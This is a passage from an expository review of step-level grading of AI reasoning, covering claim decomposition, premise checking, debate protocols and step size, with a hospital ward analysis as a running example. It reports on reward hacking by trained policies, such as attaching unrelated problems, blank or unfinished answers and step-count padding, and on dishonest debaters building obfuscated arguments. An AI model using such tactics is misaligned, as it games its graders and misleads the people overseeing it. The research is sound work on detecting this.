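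The same difficulty arises in pure deduction. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) presents puzzles in which a model must work out the price of a dish from statements comparing it with other dishes. Half of the puzzles had a necessary statement removed, so the right answer was "Unknown". On a solvable puzzle, a model could make several correct deductions, miss the ones that lead to the price and answer "Unknown". Only that last step would be wrong, and to detect the error a judge would have to look for the missed deductions, which amounts to solving the puzzle.

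Rewarding final answers didn't work here either. Liu and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on a hard version of these puzzles, and all three ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which was correct for half the puzzles. When the researchers added one complete correct derivation to each group of attempts, accuracy rose to between 60.6% and 99.3%, depending on the model. This supports giving models guidance about their reasoning, but the derivations came from the rules that generated the puzzles, so the result isn't evidence that a judge could have supplied them.

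For open-ended answers, a second reward can address some omissions. A short answer may be entirely correct and still too thin to be useful, so Ma and colleagues combined their sentence grader with a model that compares whole answers. On 94 difficult questions, the untrained policy gave 48 answers in which every sentence was correct. Training with the sentence grader alone raised this to 50, and training with both rewards raised it to 59. GPT-4.1 judged which sentences were correct, with the help of known mistakes that the researchers had pointed out. It also judged answers from the policy trained with both rewards more useful than the untrained policy's in 43 comparisons and less useful in 20. But a model that compares whole answers is judging outcomes, which step grading was supposed to avoid.

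### Training a policy against the judge

Finding errors in existing solutions is easier than rewarding a policy that can adapt to the grader. Rahman and colleagues tested their explaining grader on the harder task by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter policy when the grader approved its solution. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. The advantage was about as large when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem.

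Part of the advantage may come, as with Mang and colleagues' rubric rewards, from rejecting unsound solutions with right answers. The judge also passed on some of the ability of Qwen3-32B, the larger model that had labelled its training data. But the result depended on strict formatting rules for solutions. Without them, the policy learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could solve. The grader gave the attached solution full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The policy could also raise rewards based on individual step verdicts by changing the number of steps.

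uPRM was harder to exploit than a grader trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues used each as a reward for three policies, with no answer key involved. Under the grader with human labels, all three eventually wrote blank or nearly blank responses, which it scored at about 0.65. Under uPRM, two policies specialised in mathematics completed their training without such a collapse. The smaller of them averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on the answer key.

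After about 100 updates, the third policy, a general-purpose model, learned another way to get high scores from uPRM. Given (*c* − 23)/2 = (2*c* + 5)/7 to solve, it wrote that it would cross-multiply, restated the equation and stopped. uPRM scored this response 0.98. Nothing in the response was false, so a perfect judge of validity would not have marked it down.

Such a response is obviously unfinished, and the researchers could also track accuracy on problems with known answers. A policy trained to write ward analyses might instead learn to leave out any cause that was hard to assess. Its reports would look complete and its rewards would rise, but the hospital would have no accuracy figure it could use to detect the problem.

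## Can open-ended reasoning be split into claims that are checked one by one?

A judge that grades a whole step often has to assess several claims at once. Step 3 of the ward analysis, for example, implies that another ward kept the old catheter supplier, that infections rose there too, and that the supplier is therefore not to blame. Fact-checkers often split such text into *atomic claims*, each containing one piece of information, and check them separately. Hospital records would settle the first two claims, so a grader could verify much of the trace without knowing why infections rose. But records can't show whether the third claim follows from the first two, and an analysis can still draw a false conclusion from true claims.

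### From text to separate claims

A full version of the procedure has five stages.

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. Researchers call this *decontextualisation*.
3. For each claim that the writer inferred, identify the earlier claims it relies on. This is *premise linking*.
4. Check facts against evidence and inferences against their premises.
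5. Combine the verdicts.

FActScore, published in 2023, made checking text claim by claim popular. It splits a biography written by a language model into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, published in 2024, rewrites the claims in long answers so that each can be understood alone, then checks them with web searches. Both methods treat the claims as unconnected facts and do not link any claim to its premises.

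Even the first two stages, splitting and rewriting, are hard to get right. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting it produces "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. A rewriting step might turn this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but the rewritten claim is false because it puts the decade back in. *DnDScore* therefore gives the checking model both versions, the short claim to verify and the longer one as context.

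They tested several combinations on the same biographies, which 12 language models had written. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| How the claims were prepared | Each claim checked alone | Each claim checked with context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewritten | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewritten, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Split and rewritten together | 47.7% | 51.6% |

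The highest apparent accuracy was nearly double the lowest for the same biographies. A higher score isn't necessarily a better one. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that only 86% of the claims from one splitting method followed from their source sentences. *MedScore* (2025), which checks free-form medical answers, found that scores also depend heavily on the verification method. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), researchers seldom specify how to split and verify, and they write prompts with different aims, such as making claims as small as possible or covering the whole text. A fixed procedure may still rank answers sensibly, but scores from different procedures aren't comparable.

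Errors in splitting text into claims may have little effect on an average score. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 text segments and found splitting problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting all 11 changed the average score over the 120 segments by only 0.006. In an argument, however, one small shift in meaning can decide whether a step is supported. If a model rewrote the ward analyst's "swab testing changed" as "swab testing doubled", it would add the fact that step 5 lacks.

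### Does splitting make checking more accurate?

The usual reason for splitting is that a long claim can pass because most of it is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so that a model accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure when a splitting model leaves a compound claim intact. Splitting exposes the false part, but the result still depends on how the grader combines the verdicts. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as rejecting the claim if any part is refuted. A majority vote would still accept the claim with two true parts and one false one.

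Tests of whether splitting helps have given mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and gave specialised checkers no consistent gain, while multiplying the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy. Some questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them.

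*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers split 399 complex claims, taken from rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news, into 1,169 parts. Annotators read news articles published within two days of each event, labelled every part as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label. A model then judged each whole claim. Splitting improved the model's accuracy significantly only when each part came with its own evidence. When all the evidence was repeated after every part, splitting did not help and often reduced accuracy.

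Wrong labels on individual claims also caused errors in the overall verdict, but a checker that answered "unverified" when in doubt did less harm than one that guessed. For the ward, this means a grader would need to match each claim to the relevant records and should be able to answer "unverified" when the records don't cover the claim.

### Checking an inference against its premises

A claim that follows from earlier claims can be checked against them, just as a factual claim can be checked against documents. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A language model identifies these premises, and the grader then checks the step against only them, so that the rest of the solution is not a distraction.

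The links also let a grader assess each step after the first error individually. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish a step that contains its own mistake from an *accumulation error*, an otherwise sound step that relies on a faulty one. A later step that doesn't depend on the mistake can still count as correct.

They tested this on solutions to maths problems. With premise links, GPT-4o classified 79.8% of steps correctly on GSM8K and 76.5% on MATH, compared with 68.5% and 66.5% when it was given everything up to the step. The effect was largest for accumulation errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified 12% of these errors without the links and 57.5% with them, though its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8% to 88.8%. A smaller Llama model did worse with links on MATH. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the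 researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 error labels they inspected.

A mathematical step usually either follows from its premises or doesn't. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) handles less certain inferences by using a model to estimate the probability that some premises imply a claim. Given the premises "Sarah put on her running shoes", "She stretched by the sidewalk" and "The sun was setting", such a model might give "Sarah is going for an evening run" a probability of 0.85. The paper's method, ARES, applies these estimates to a whole chain.

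1. It starts from *base claims*, which it takes as given.
2. It estimates the probability that the claims accepted so far imply the next one.
3. It accepts that claim with the estimated probability and moves on.
4. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the estimates for each claim.

Suppose the model gives step 5 of the ward analysis a probability of 0.6. It gives step 6 a probability of 0.3 if step 5 is accepted and 0.05 if it isn't. The score of step 6 is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2. A judge that took step 5 for granted would give step 6 a score of 0.3.

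ARES comes with a statistical guarantee. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 repetitions give a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of the value that unlimited repetitions would give. This limits random error, but if the underlying model misjudges which claims follow from others, the scores will be wrong however many repetitions are run.

ARES did best on artificial chains of abstract rules, from which You et al. removed one rule so that every step depending on it became unsound. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES reached an F1 of 0.90 (here averaged over sound and unsound steps), while a judge that read the whole chain reached 0.63. The advantage almost disappeared on more natural material. ARES scored 0.640 on a collection of mathematical solutions, compared with 0.643 for the judge, and 0.708 on a set of long traces, compared with 0.699 for a simpler check that used all earlier steps as premises.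 You et al. note that errors spread less in natural traces, and that annotators don't always mark the errors that do spread.

### The ward analysis, claim by claim

Splitting the ward analysis produces claims that call for different kinds of check.

| Claim | What would settle it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections doubled in March | Infection records | Fact |
| Another ward kept the old supplier | Purchasing records | Fact |
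| Recorded infections rose on that ward too | Infection records | Fact |
| Swab testing changed in March | Laboratory records | Fact |
| The change in testing could have doubled the detected cases | Whether the premises include a large enough increase in testing | Inference |
| The rise is mostly better detection | All the evidence for and against each likely cause | Weighing evidence |

A grader checks a fact by comparing the claim with a record, which may itself be wrong or out of date. Ma and colleagues' grader allows for this risk. Checking an inference requires no record, because the grader takes the premises as given and works out what follows from them. Lee and Hockenmaier's comparison suggested that a model that does one of these well may do the other badly.

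A grader also has to sort the claims before checking them. Step 4, that testing changed, is the analyst's observation and doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3, so ARES would reject it as unsupported unless someone supplied it as a base claim. If ARES rejected an observation that counted against the conclusion, the conclusion would look stronger than it should. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) has GPT-5 link steps to their premises but builds its tree only from steps classed as verifiable, so a tree of the ward analysis could leave out the conclusion.

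Neither kind of check works well on that conclusion. No record shows why infections rose, and the earlier claims don't imply that better detection was the main reason. A strict check of inference would reject the conclusion however good the evidence was, because one more fact could always overturn it. A probability expresses partial support better, but it reflects only the premises in the trace. If we learned that Sarah had just come home from her run, we would no longer expect her to be setting out, although the three original statements would still be true. Similarly, if we learned that half the nurses left in March, better detection would be a less likely explanation, although the analyst's observations would still be true.

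Weighing evidence requires comparing how well each explanation accounts for all the facts together. A grader can't make this comparison by checking each claim separately, because a fact may support an explanation only in combination with another fact. An increase in testing supports the explanation that detection improved if the share of positive swabs stayed the same, but supports it much less if that share doubled.

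### How an argument fails when every claim passes

Splitting a text into smaller claims doesn't reveal what the text leaves out. If the analyst never mentions staffing, there is no claim about staffing to check.

Selective evidence is harder to notice because the text does address the issue. Suppose infections rose on only one of six other wards that kept the old supplier. The analyst writes that a ward with the old supplier also saw a rise, and so she rules out the new supplier as the cause. Her statement and the inference she draws from it would both pass, even though the other five wards suggest that the new supplier may have been the cause.

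The meaning of a word can also shift between claims. In step 1 an infection is a positive swab. If the analyst later writes that infections hadn't really increased, she may mean that the number of ill patients hadn't risen. Each claim can be true in its own sense, even though she reasons as if they were about the same thing. Careful rewriting would show the difference, but a model that used "infections" in both claims would hide it.

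Small uncertainties accumulate over many claims, just as a judge's errors do over many steps, but the percentage of supported claims doesn't reflect this. An argument that needs all twenty of its claims to be true could score 95% even if one is false.

Much of a false claim can pass when its parts are checked one by one. Among Akhter and colleagues' rumours, about 20% of the whole claims were false, but only 8% of their parts were. A claim had about three parts on average. Even if every false part came from a false claim, roughly six in ten parts of the false claims would have been labelled true or unverified.

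### Obfuscated arguments

Someone who wants to defend a wrong answer can exploit this gap. The danger became clear in research on *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers. They split a disputed claim into smaller ones, choose one to dispute further, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

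In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the role of AI systems debating physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer so that neither side knew which step was false. The honest debater could only reply that there had to be a mistake somewhere. But honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can make the same reply to them, so the judge had no good way to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Their evidence was a set of worked examples, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

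*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers, slightly simplified here. Let *N* be the product of two different, very large primes. A quick test shows that *N* isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the whole numbers from 2 to √*N* into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but finding it would mean narrowing down a factor of *N*, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. A grader that scored the claims separately would find 99.9% of them true.

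A judge could learn to distrust this argument because its form is suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscated physics arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

An obvious remedy is to make the debaters write out their arguments completely, in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and others proposed a version of this in 2024 in which an honest debater can win efficiently. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in full for a human. Debaters would then have to examine only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

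### Putting probabilities on the claims

Unlike earlier forms of debate, prover-estimator debate does not require the honest side to locate the false claim. One system, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human can judge. The prover receives a reward for correctly identifying the direction of an error, and the reward is greater for larger errors.

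Suppose a dishonest prover splits the prime-number argument into claims about ten ranges. The estimator knows that one claim is false but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false one either, so she will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing even though nobody can refute her argument.

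The drawback is that an honest prover can also lose if her argument is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this delicacy with a number *ρ*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each could overturn it half the time. By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. To overturn it, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

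The theorem shows that an honest prover wins on average if she can split the argument in a sufficiently stable way and knows the answers to the subclaims. It also shows that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates, using not much more computing effort than she does. The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are delicate, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

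The guarantees weaken quickly as arguments grow. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, it is 1/256, although a single correct challenge in the last round can earn up to 1. The bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

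A more basic obstacle in the ward case is that the theorem assumes a rule for deriving the right conclusion from correct answers to the subclaims. In the drug example, the rule is to count studies. Nobody has a rule for how much a rise on a second ward should count against the supplier, or for how to weigh a change in testing against a change in staffing. The protocol could help people find out whether the facts in the analysis are reliable, but they would still need to agree on what conclusion those facts support.

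### Questions about the whole analysis

A rubric written for a particular question can cover some of what claim-by-claim checking misses, because its criteria need not come from the sentences in the trace. For the ward question, the criteria might include the following.

- Does the analysis consider a change in staffing?
- Does it compare the share of positive swabs before and after testing changed?
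- Does it report on every ward that kept the old supplier?
- Does "infection" mean the same thing throughout?

An experienced infection-control nurse could write these criteria without knowing why infections rose. Applying them would reveal the missing discussion of staffing, the five unmentioned wards and the shift in meaning. The individual claims would still need to be checked, because an analyst could meet the criteria with invented figures.

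The ward rubric covers only the causes its writer thought of. Mang and colleagues screened their mathematics rubrics with an answer key, but nobody could do that here. A policy trained on the ward rubric might learn to dismiss staffing in one sentence, which would satisfy the criterion as written. A stricter criterion could be whether the evidence favours better detection over every other likely cause, but to apply it the judge would have to answer the hospital's original question.

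## How large should a graded step be?

A grader can treat the ward analysis as a single step, as the analyst's six steps or as a dozen atomic claims. This choice may change the score and which sentence gets the blame, even though the text is the same. Grading only the outcome is the extreme case. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward model is a process reward model that treats the whole trace as one step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes step size as a recurring question in research on graders. In mathematics, developers can try several sizes and keep the one that leads to the most right answers, but the hospital has no such test.

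### How developers cut traces

Most developers start a new step at every blank line. This takes no extra work, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that it can split a piece of code, a long derivation or a list of cases. Suppose the analyst had written "Three things changed in March:", followed by a list with a blank line before each item. The first step would contain almost no information, and the second might be "a new catheter supplier", which isn't a sentence. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

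Some developers have the policy label its own steps. Wang and colleagues reward a step when it raises the likelihood of a reference answer to a new high. They identify steps by their numbered headings and give no step reward to a trace without them. *PRPO* (2026) argues that this works poorly for models that have not learned to write such headings. It instead splits the trace where the model was least certain of the next token, on the theory that a new thought often starts there.

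*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar signal. It ends a segment after a fixed number of tokens to which the model gave a low probability, even in the middle of a sentence. This is acceptable because the method scores a segment by the change in prefix value, and a prefix has a value wherever it stops. A judge asked whether each segment is valid could not assess half a sentence.

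Other methods divide reasoning by meaning. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, *ReCEval* divides sentences into smaller units by analysing who did what to whom, and other researchers prompt a language model to choose the boundaries. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the field still has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends. It reports that graders sometimes penalise valid reasoning merely because it was split at an awkward point.

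### What small and large steps miss

Small steps make errors easier to locate. If a grader rejects a ten-sentence step, the verdict doesn't show which sentence was wrong, and a policy trained on that verdict learns to avoid all ten.

But a small step may contain too little to judge. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a response that repeats its own sentences. A model that scored single tokens still gave high rewards to parts of the repetition, while one that scored longer, meaningful segments gave the repeated sentences low rewards. This is only one example, but a grader might plausibly need a whole sentence to recognise a repetition.

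More steps also mean more verdicts, and a judge must get every one right to label the whole trace correctly. When scores are based on rollouts, smaller steps make the random error larger relative to the progress being measured. Suppose a trace raises the prefix value from 0.3 to 0.8. If a developer treats it as one step and samples eight rollouts at each end, the measured progress will be about 0.5, with a typical random error of about 0.2. If the developer cuts it into ten steps, each makes progress of 0.05 on average, but the typical error for a step in the middle is 0.25, five times the progress. Guo and colleagues note that the value may not change across a very short segment.

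### Totals that do not depend on the cut

In the earlier example, the likelihood of the reference answer was 0.10 after the analyst's first step, then 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80 after the next three. The gains from those three steps are

(log₂ 0.05 − log₂ 0.10) + (log₂ 0.40 − log₂ 0.05) + (log₂ 0.80 − log₂ 0.40) = −1 + 3 + 1 = 3 bits

The terms for 0.05 and 0.40 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving log₂ 0.80 − log₂ 0.10. This is a *telescoping* sum. If the supplier hypothesis and its refutation count as one step, the gains are 2 bits and 1 bit, which also add to 3. Progress also telescopes, because it is a difference between two prefix values.

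Where the steps are divided still determines which sentences get credit during training. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each segment changes the probability of the reference answer, and adds a multiple of that change to the reward for every token in the segment. The analyst's hypothesis lowers the probability by 0.05, so its tokens are penalised if it is a separate step, but they earn credit if it shares a step with the refutation, because the two together raise the probability by 0.30.

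Telescoping also fails if a developer sets negative gains to zero. The analyst would then earn 4 bits for three steps but only 3 bits if the first two were merged. The extra bit rewards the analyst for raising a false suspicion and then withdrawing it. The developer could prevent this by rewarding only new highs.

### Averages, products and minimums

Graders that give each step a score between 0 and 1 need another way to combine the scores. The table compares three common rules on a ten-step trace with one weak step, two padded versions of that trace, and a trace with five weak steps.

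| Rule | Nine steps at 1, one at 0.2 | With ten trivial steps at 1 added | With ten trivial steps at 0.98 added | Five steps at 1, five at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging the scores lets trivial steps dilute the weak one. Trivial steps leave a product unchanged only if they score exactly 1, and graders are seldom that certain. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.13 for a hundred. The 0.13 may be a fair estimate for a long proof that needs every step and whose errors are independent. But if a grader gives 0.98 to every step it has no objection to, the product mostly measures how many steps the trace is divided into. Taking the *n*th root of a product of *n* scores removes this penalty, but padding can then raise the score again. The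 first trace in the table would score 0.85, and adding ten perfect steps would raise it to 0.92.

The minimum gain does not reflect padding or the number of weak steps. It also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. In the ward example, it is −1 bit with three steps, but +1 bit if the first two are merged.

### Scoring a step on the assumption that earlier ones are sound

Multiplying scores can count the same doubt twice. Suppose the analyst claims that testing doubled, which has a 60% chance of being true, and then infers that detected cases could have doubled. If the inference is sound whenever the claim is true, a grader that scores each step only on whether it is right will give both steps 0.6. The product of those scores is 0.36, but the chance that both steps are right is 0.6.

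*Conditional scoring* avoids this by asking how likely a step is to be sound given that the earlier ones were. The claim still gets 0.6, but the inference now gets 1, and the product is 0.6. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a grader this way. Let *h*ₜ be the probability that a trace goes wrong at step *t* if it hasn't done so before. The probability that it gets through all *T* steps is

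*S* = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even if errors are related. The reward for step *t* is log(1 − *h*ₜ), so the rewards add up to log *S*. No step can earn more than zero, so padding never raises the total. Splitting a step in two leaves the total unchanged if the grader's scores are consistent, as when a step scored 0.81 becomes two steps scored 0.9 each. A trained grader won't always be consistent.

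Zhang and colleagues count a trace as wrong once it can no longer reach the right answer. They trained their grader on the Math-Shepherd labels, which come from rollouts and an answer key, so its scores reflect whether a step leads to the right answer more than whether the step is valid. When they used it to guide Qwen2.5-Math-7B's search through 100 candidates on MATH-500, the search found the right answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the best other grader they tested.

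A judge could answer the conditional question without an answer key, but the product would still treat every step as essential. The ward analyst's conclusion doesn't depend on her suspicion of the supplier, so a weakness in that suspicion shouldn't count against the conclusion.

### How policies exploit the number of steps

Rahman and colleagues, whose grader learned from votes on each step, tried several ways to use its verdicts as rewards for a policy. One reward combined the share of approved steps with the verdict on the whole solution:

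reward = 0.4 × (approved steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. It had previously converted 17 from base *b* in one step. Now it mentioned the number in one step, wrote it as 1 × *b* + 7 in another and simplified this to *b* + 7 in a third.

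Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it. If the grader rejected only that step, it would approve 38 of the 39 steps, or 97%. If it rejected one step of the shorter solution, it would approve 95%. Rewarding the share of approved steps produced the least accurate policy of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared.

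Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each approved step a reward of 1/*n* and each rejected step −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps. An approved step therefore earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, and the policy began to put entire solutions into a single step. The grader still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually approved the first part, which was enough to keep the policy's reward positive.

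The formula with the best results reinforced only the steps the grader approved in a successful solution and discouraged only the steps it rejected in a failed one. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the reward used only the verdict on the whole solution. But without a penalty for extra steps, this formula also led to ever longer solutions, in which the grader found few errors.

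Rahman and colleagues' policy marked its own steps, which made the step count easy to manipulate. Splitting the text at blank lines wouldn't prevent this, since a policy can learn to add or remove them. Having a separate model choose the boundaries would make manipulation harder, though the policy would still write that model's input.

### Experiments that vary step size

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a grader scores partial solutions during a search. The usual method scores them at every blank line and continues only the best. More than half the time, a solution's score changed by less than 1% of the grader's range over two steps, so many checks added little.

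For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, grading every third step raised the best accuracy by about 4% over grading every step. It also reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computation that grading every step used to reach 87.5%. A smaller Qwen model, paired with a larger grader, did best when the grader checked every second step and worse when it checked every fourth. A Llama model without special training in mathematics did best when the grader checked every step.

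Chen and colleagues suggest that three steps separated by blank lines may form a more coherent thought than one. That is plausible, but grading less often also frees computation for exploring more solutions, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The same difficulty affects a test in *GRPO-VPS*, which varied the number of uncertain tokens per segment. Given equal training time, segments with four such tokens led to better accuracy than segments with two, because shorter segments required more measurements and slowed training. Using uncertain tokens to place the cuts also worked better than dividing each solution into six equal parts.

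Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence from outside mathematics in *Breaking the Long Horizon*. They trained models to write long reports one segment at a time. For each segment, the model wrote eight versions that continued the same prefix, and a judge scored them from 0 to 5 on how well they fitted the section heading, followed from the earlier text and addressed the question. Because the versions share a prefix, they can be compared directly, unlike the fifth steps of two different solutions.

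The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model performed on two collections of writing tasks when trained with different numbers of segments per report.

| Segments | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 64.3 |

Six segments worked best on both. With eight or ten, the model scored about the same on DeepResearch Bench as it did when the judge graded only complete reports (33.42). Xu and colleagues suggest that very fine divisions make the report less coherent. Six segments may also have suited the material, since the training outlines had three to six chapters. The model also wrote segment by segment, so changing the number of segments may have affected the writing as well as the grading.

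In a separate comparison, the model scored 34.16 on DeepResearch Bench when every segment received the report's total as its reward, and 35.61 when each segment received its own score. The same language model provided the training rewards and the final scores, but human readers also preferred reports from segment-level training to those from whole-report training.

Splitting reasoning into sensible steps doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Liu and colleagues, who trained models on the puzzles about dish prices, tried splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the steps with judges, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None of these rewards helped any of their three models.

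### A criterion for open-ended work

For open-ended work, a graded step should be the smallest unit of reasoning whose purpose and support a reader can state without the rest of the trace. The reader may cite an earlier conclusion as support, but shouldn't have to retrace how the analyst reached it or read ahead. Without an answer key, a judge can still grade a step's usefulness by asking what it is for, and its validity by asking what supports it. The judge can't answer either question if the step is too small.

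By this standard, atomic claims are often too small. The purchasing records clearly support "Another ward kept the old supplier", but the claim has no evident purpose on its own. Steps 4 and 5 of the ward analysis would be too large if merged. Step 4 is a claim about a change in testing, based on the records, and step 5 is an argument that such a change could explain the rise. Grading them separately makes it easier to notice that testing "changed" in one and "doubled" in the other.

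Whether the supplier hypothesis and its refutation are one step or two depends on whether the analyst gives a reason for the hypothesis. She gives none, so the smallest unit with both a purpose and support is the whole argument that the supplier is probably not to blame because infections also rose in a ward that kept the old supplier. If she had explained that infections began to rise in the week the new catheters arrived, the hypothesis would be a separate step, with its own support and the purpose of proposing a cause worth checking.

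The exchange loses 1 bit and then gains 3 if it is graded as two steps, but if it is graded as one, it gains 2 bits and the unexplained suspicion isn't penalized. A developer should therefore set the step boundaries before looking at the scores. Philosophers face a similar choice in the *generality problem*, where the reliability of a way of forming beliefs depends on how broadly one describes it.

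Xu and colleagues' results offer some support for the part of the criterion about purpose. When they stopped scoring whether a segment addressed the question, a 32-billion-parameter model's result fell from 38.84 to 35.03, slightly below its result before training. But none of their three scores measured whether the evidence supported a segment's claims, so the experiment barely tests the other part of the criterion.

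The criterion has weaknesses too. An analyst may look through the testing records before she knows what she is looking for, so the purpose of a step may become clear only later. A grader that waits until then can't guide the policy in the meantime. Readers may also disagree about what counts as a separate purpose, as the annotators in Lee and Hockenmaier's example disagreed about whether an obvious step was necessary. To test the criterion, several people could use it to divide and grade the same analyses, to see whether they agree on verdicts more often than people who grade the text between blank lines.

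## How much credit do dead ends and backtracking deserve?

The ward analyst spent two of her six steps investigating a catheter supplier, then dropped that line of inquiry. A grader could treat those steps as wasted, as harmless or as some of the best work in the trace. Many graders stop reading at the first error, so they never have to choose. Others read on but judge each step by how things turned out, which penalises any idea that proved wrong. It is fairer to judge the steps by what the analyst could expect to learn when she decided to check the supplier.

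### Why graders stop at the first error

Suppose a solver has to work out 7 × 8 + 6, writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and then adds 6 to get 60. The second step adds correctly but gives the wrong total, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct. The first-error convention avoids this disagreement by either leaving the steps after the first error ungraded or counting them all as wrong. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench around the first error for this reason, and Gadetsky and colleagues kept the convention when they trained uPRM. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the correctness of later steps "ill-defined" and instead grade prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step. A prefix counts as wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix that extends it is also wrong.

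Lightman and colleagues had more practical reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. They wanted a simple comparison with outcome supervision, and labeling later steps would have given process supervision an even bigger advantage in information. Stopping there also kept the human effort per solution about the same for both methods.

The convention works well for a solver who never revises earlier steps. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that researchers had no formal definition of a correct step and offers one, under which a single incorrect step makes the final answer wrong. But if the solver notices the slip, changes 54 to 56 and finishes with 62, the answer is right, so writing 54 was not an incorrect step under this definition. The paper also treats all steps after an error as incorrect, but acknowledges that this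 is a choice, since a later step need not depend on everything before it.
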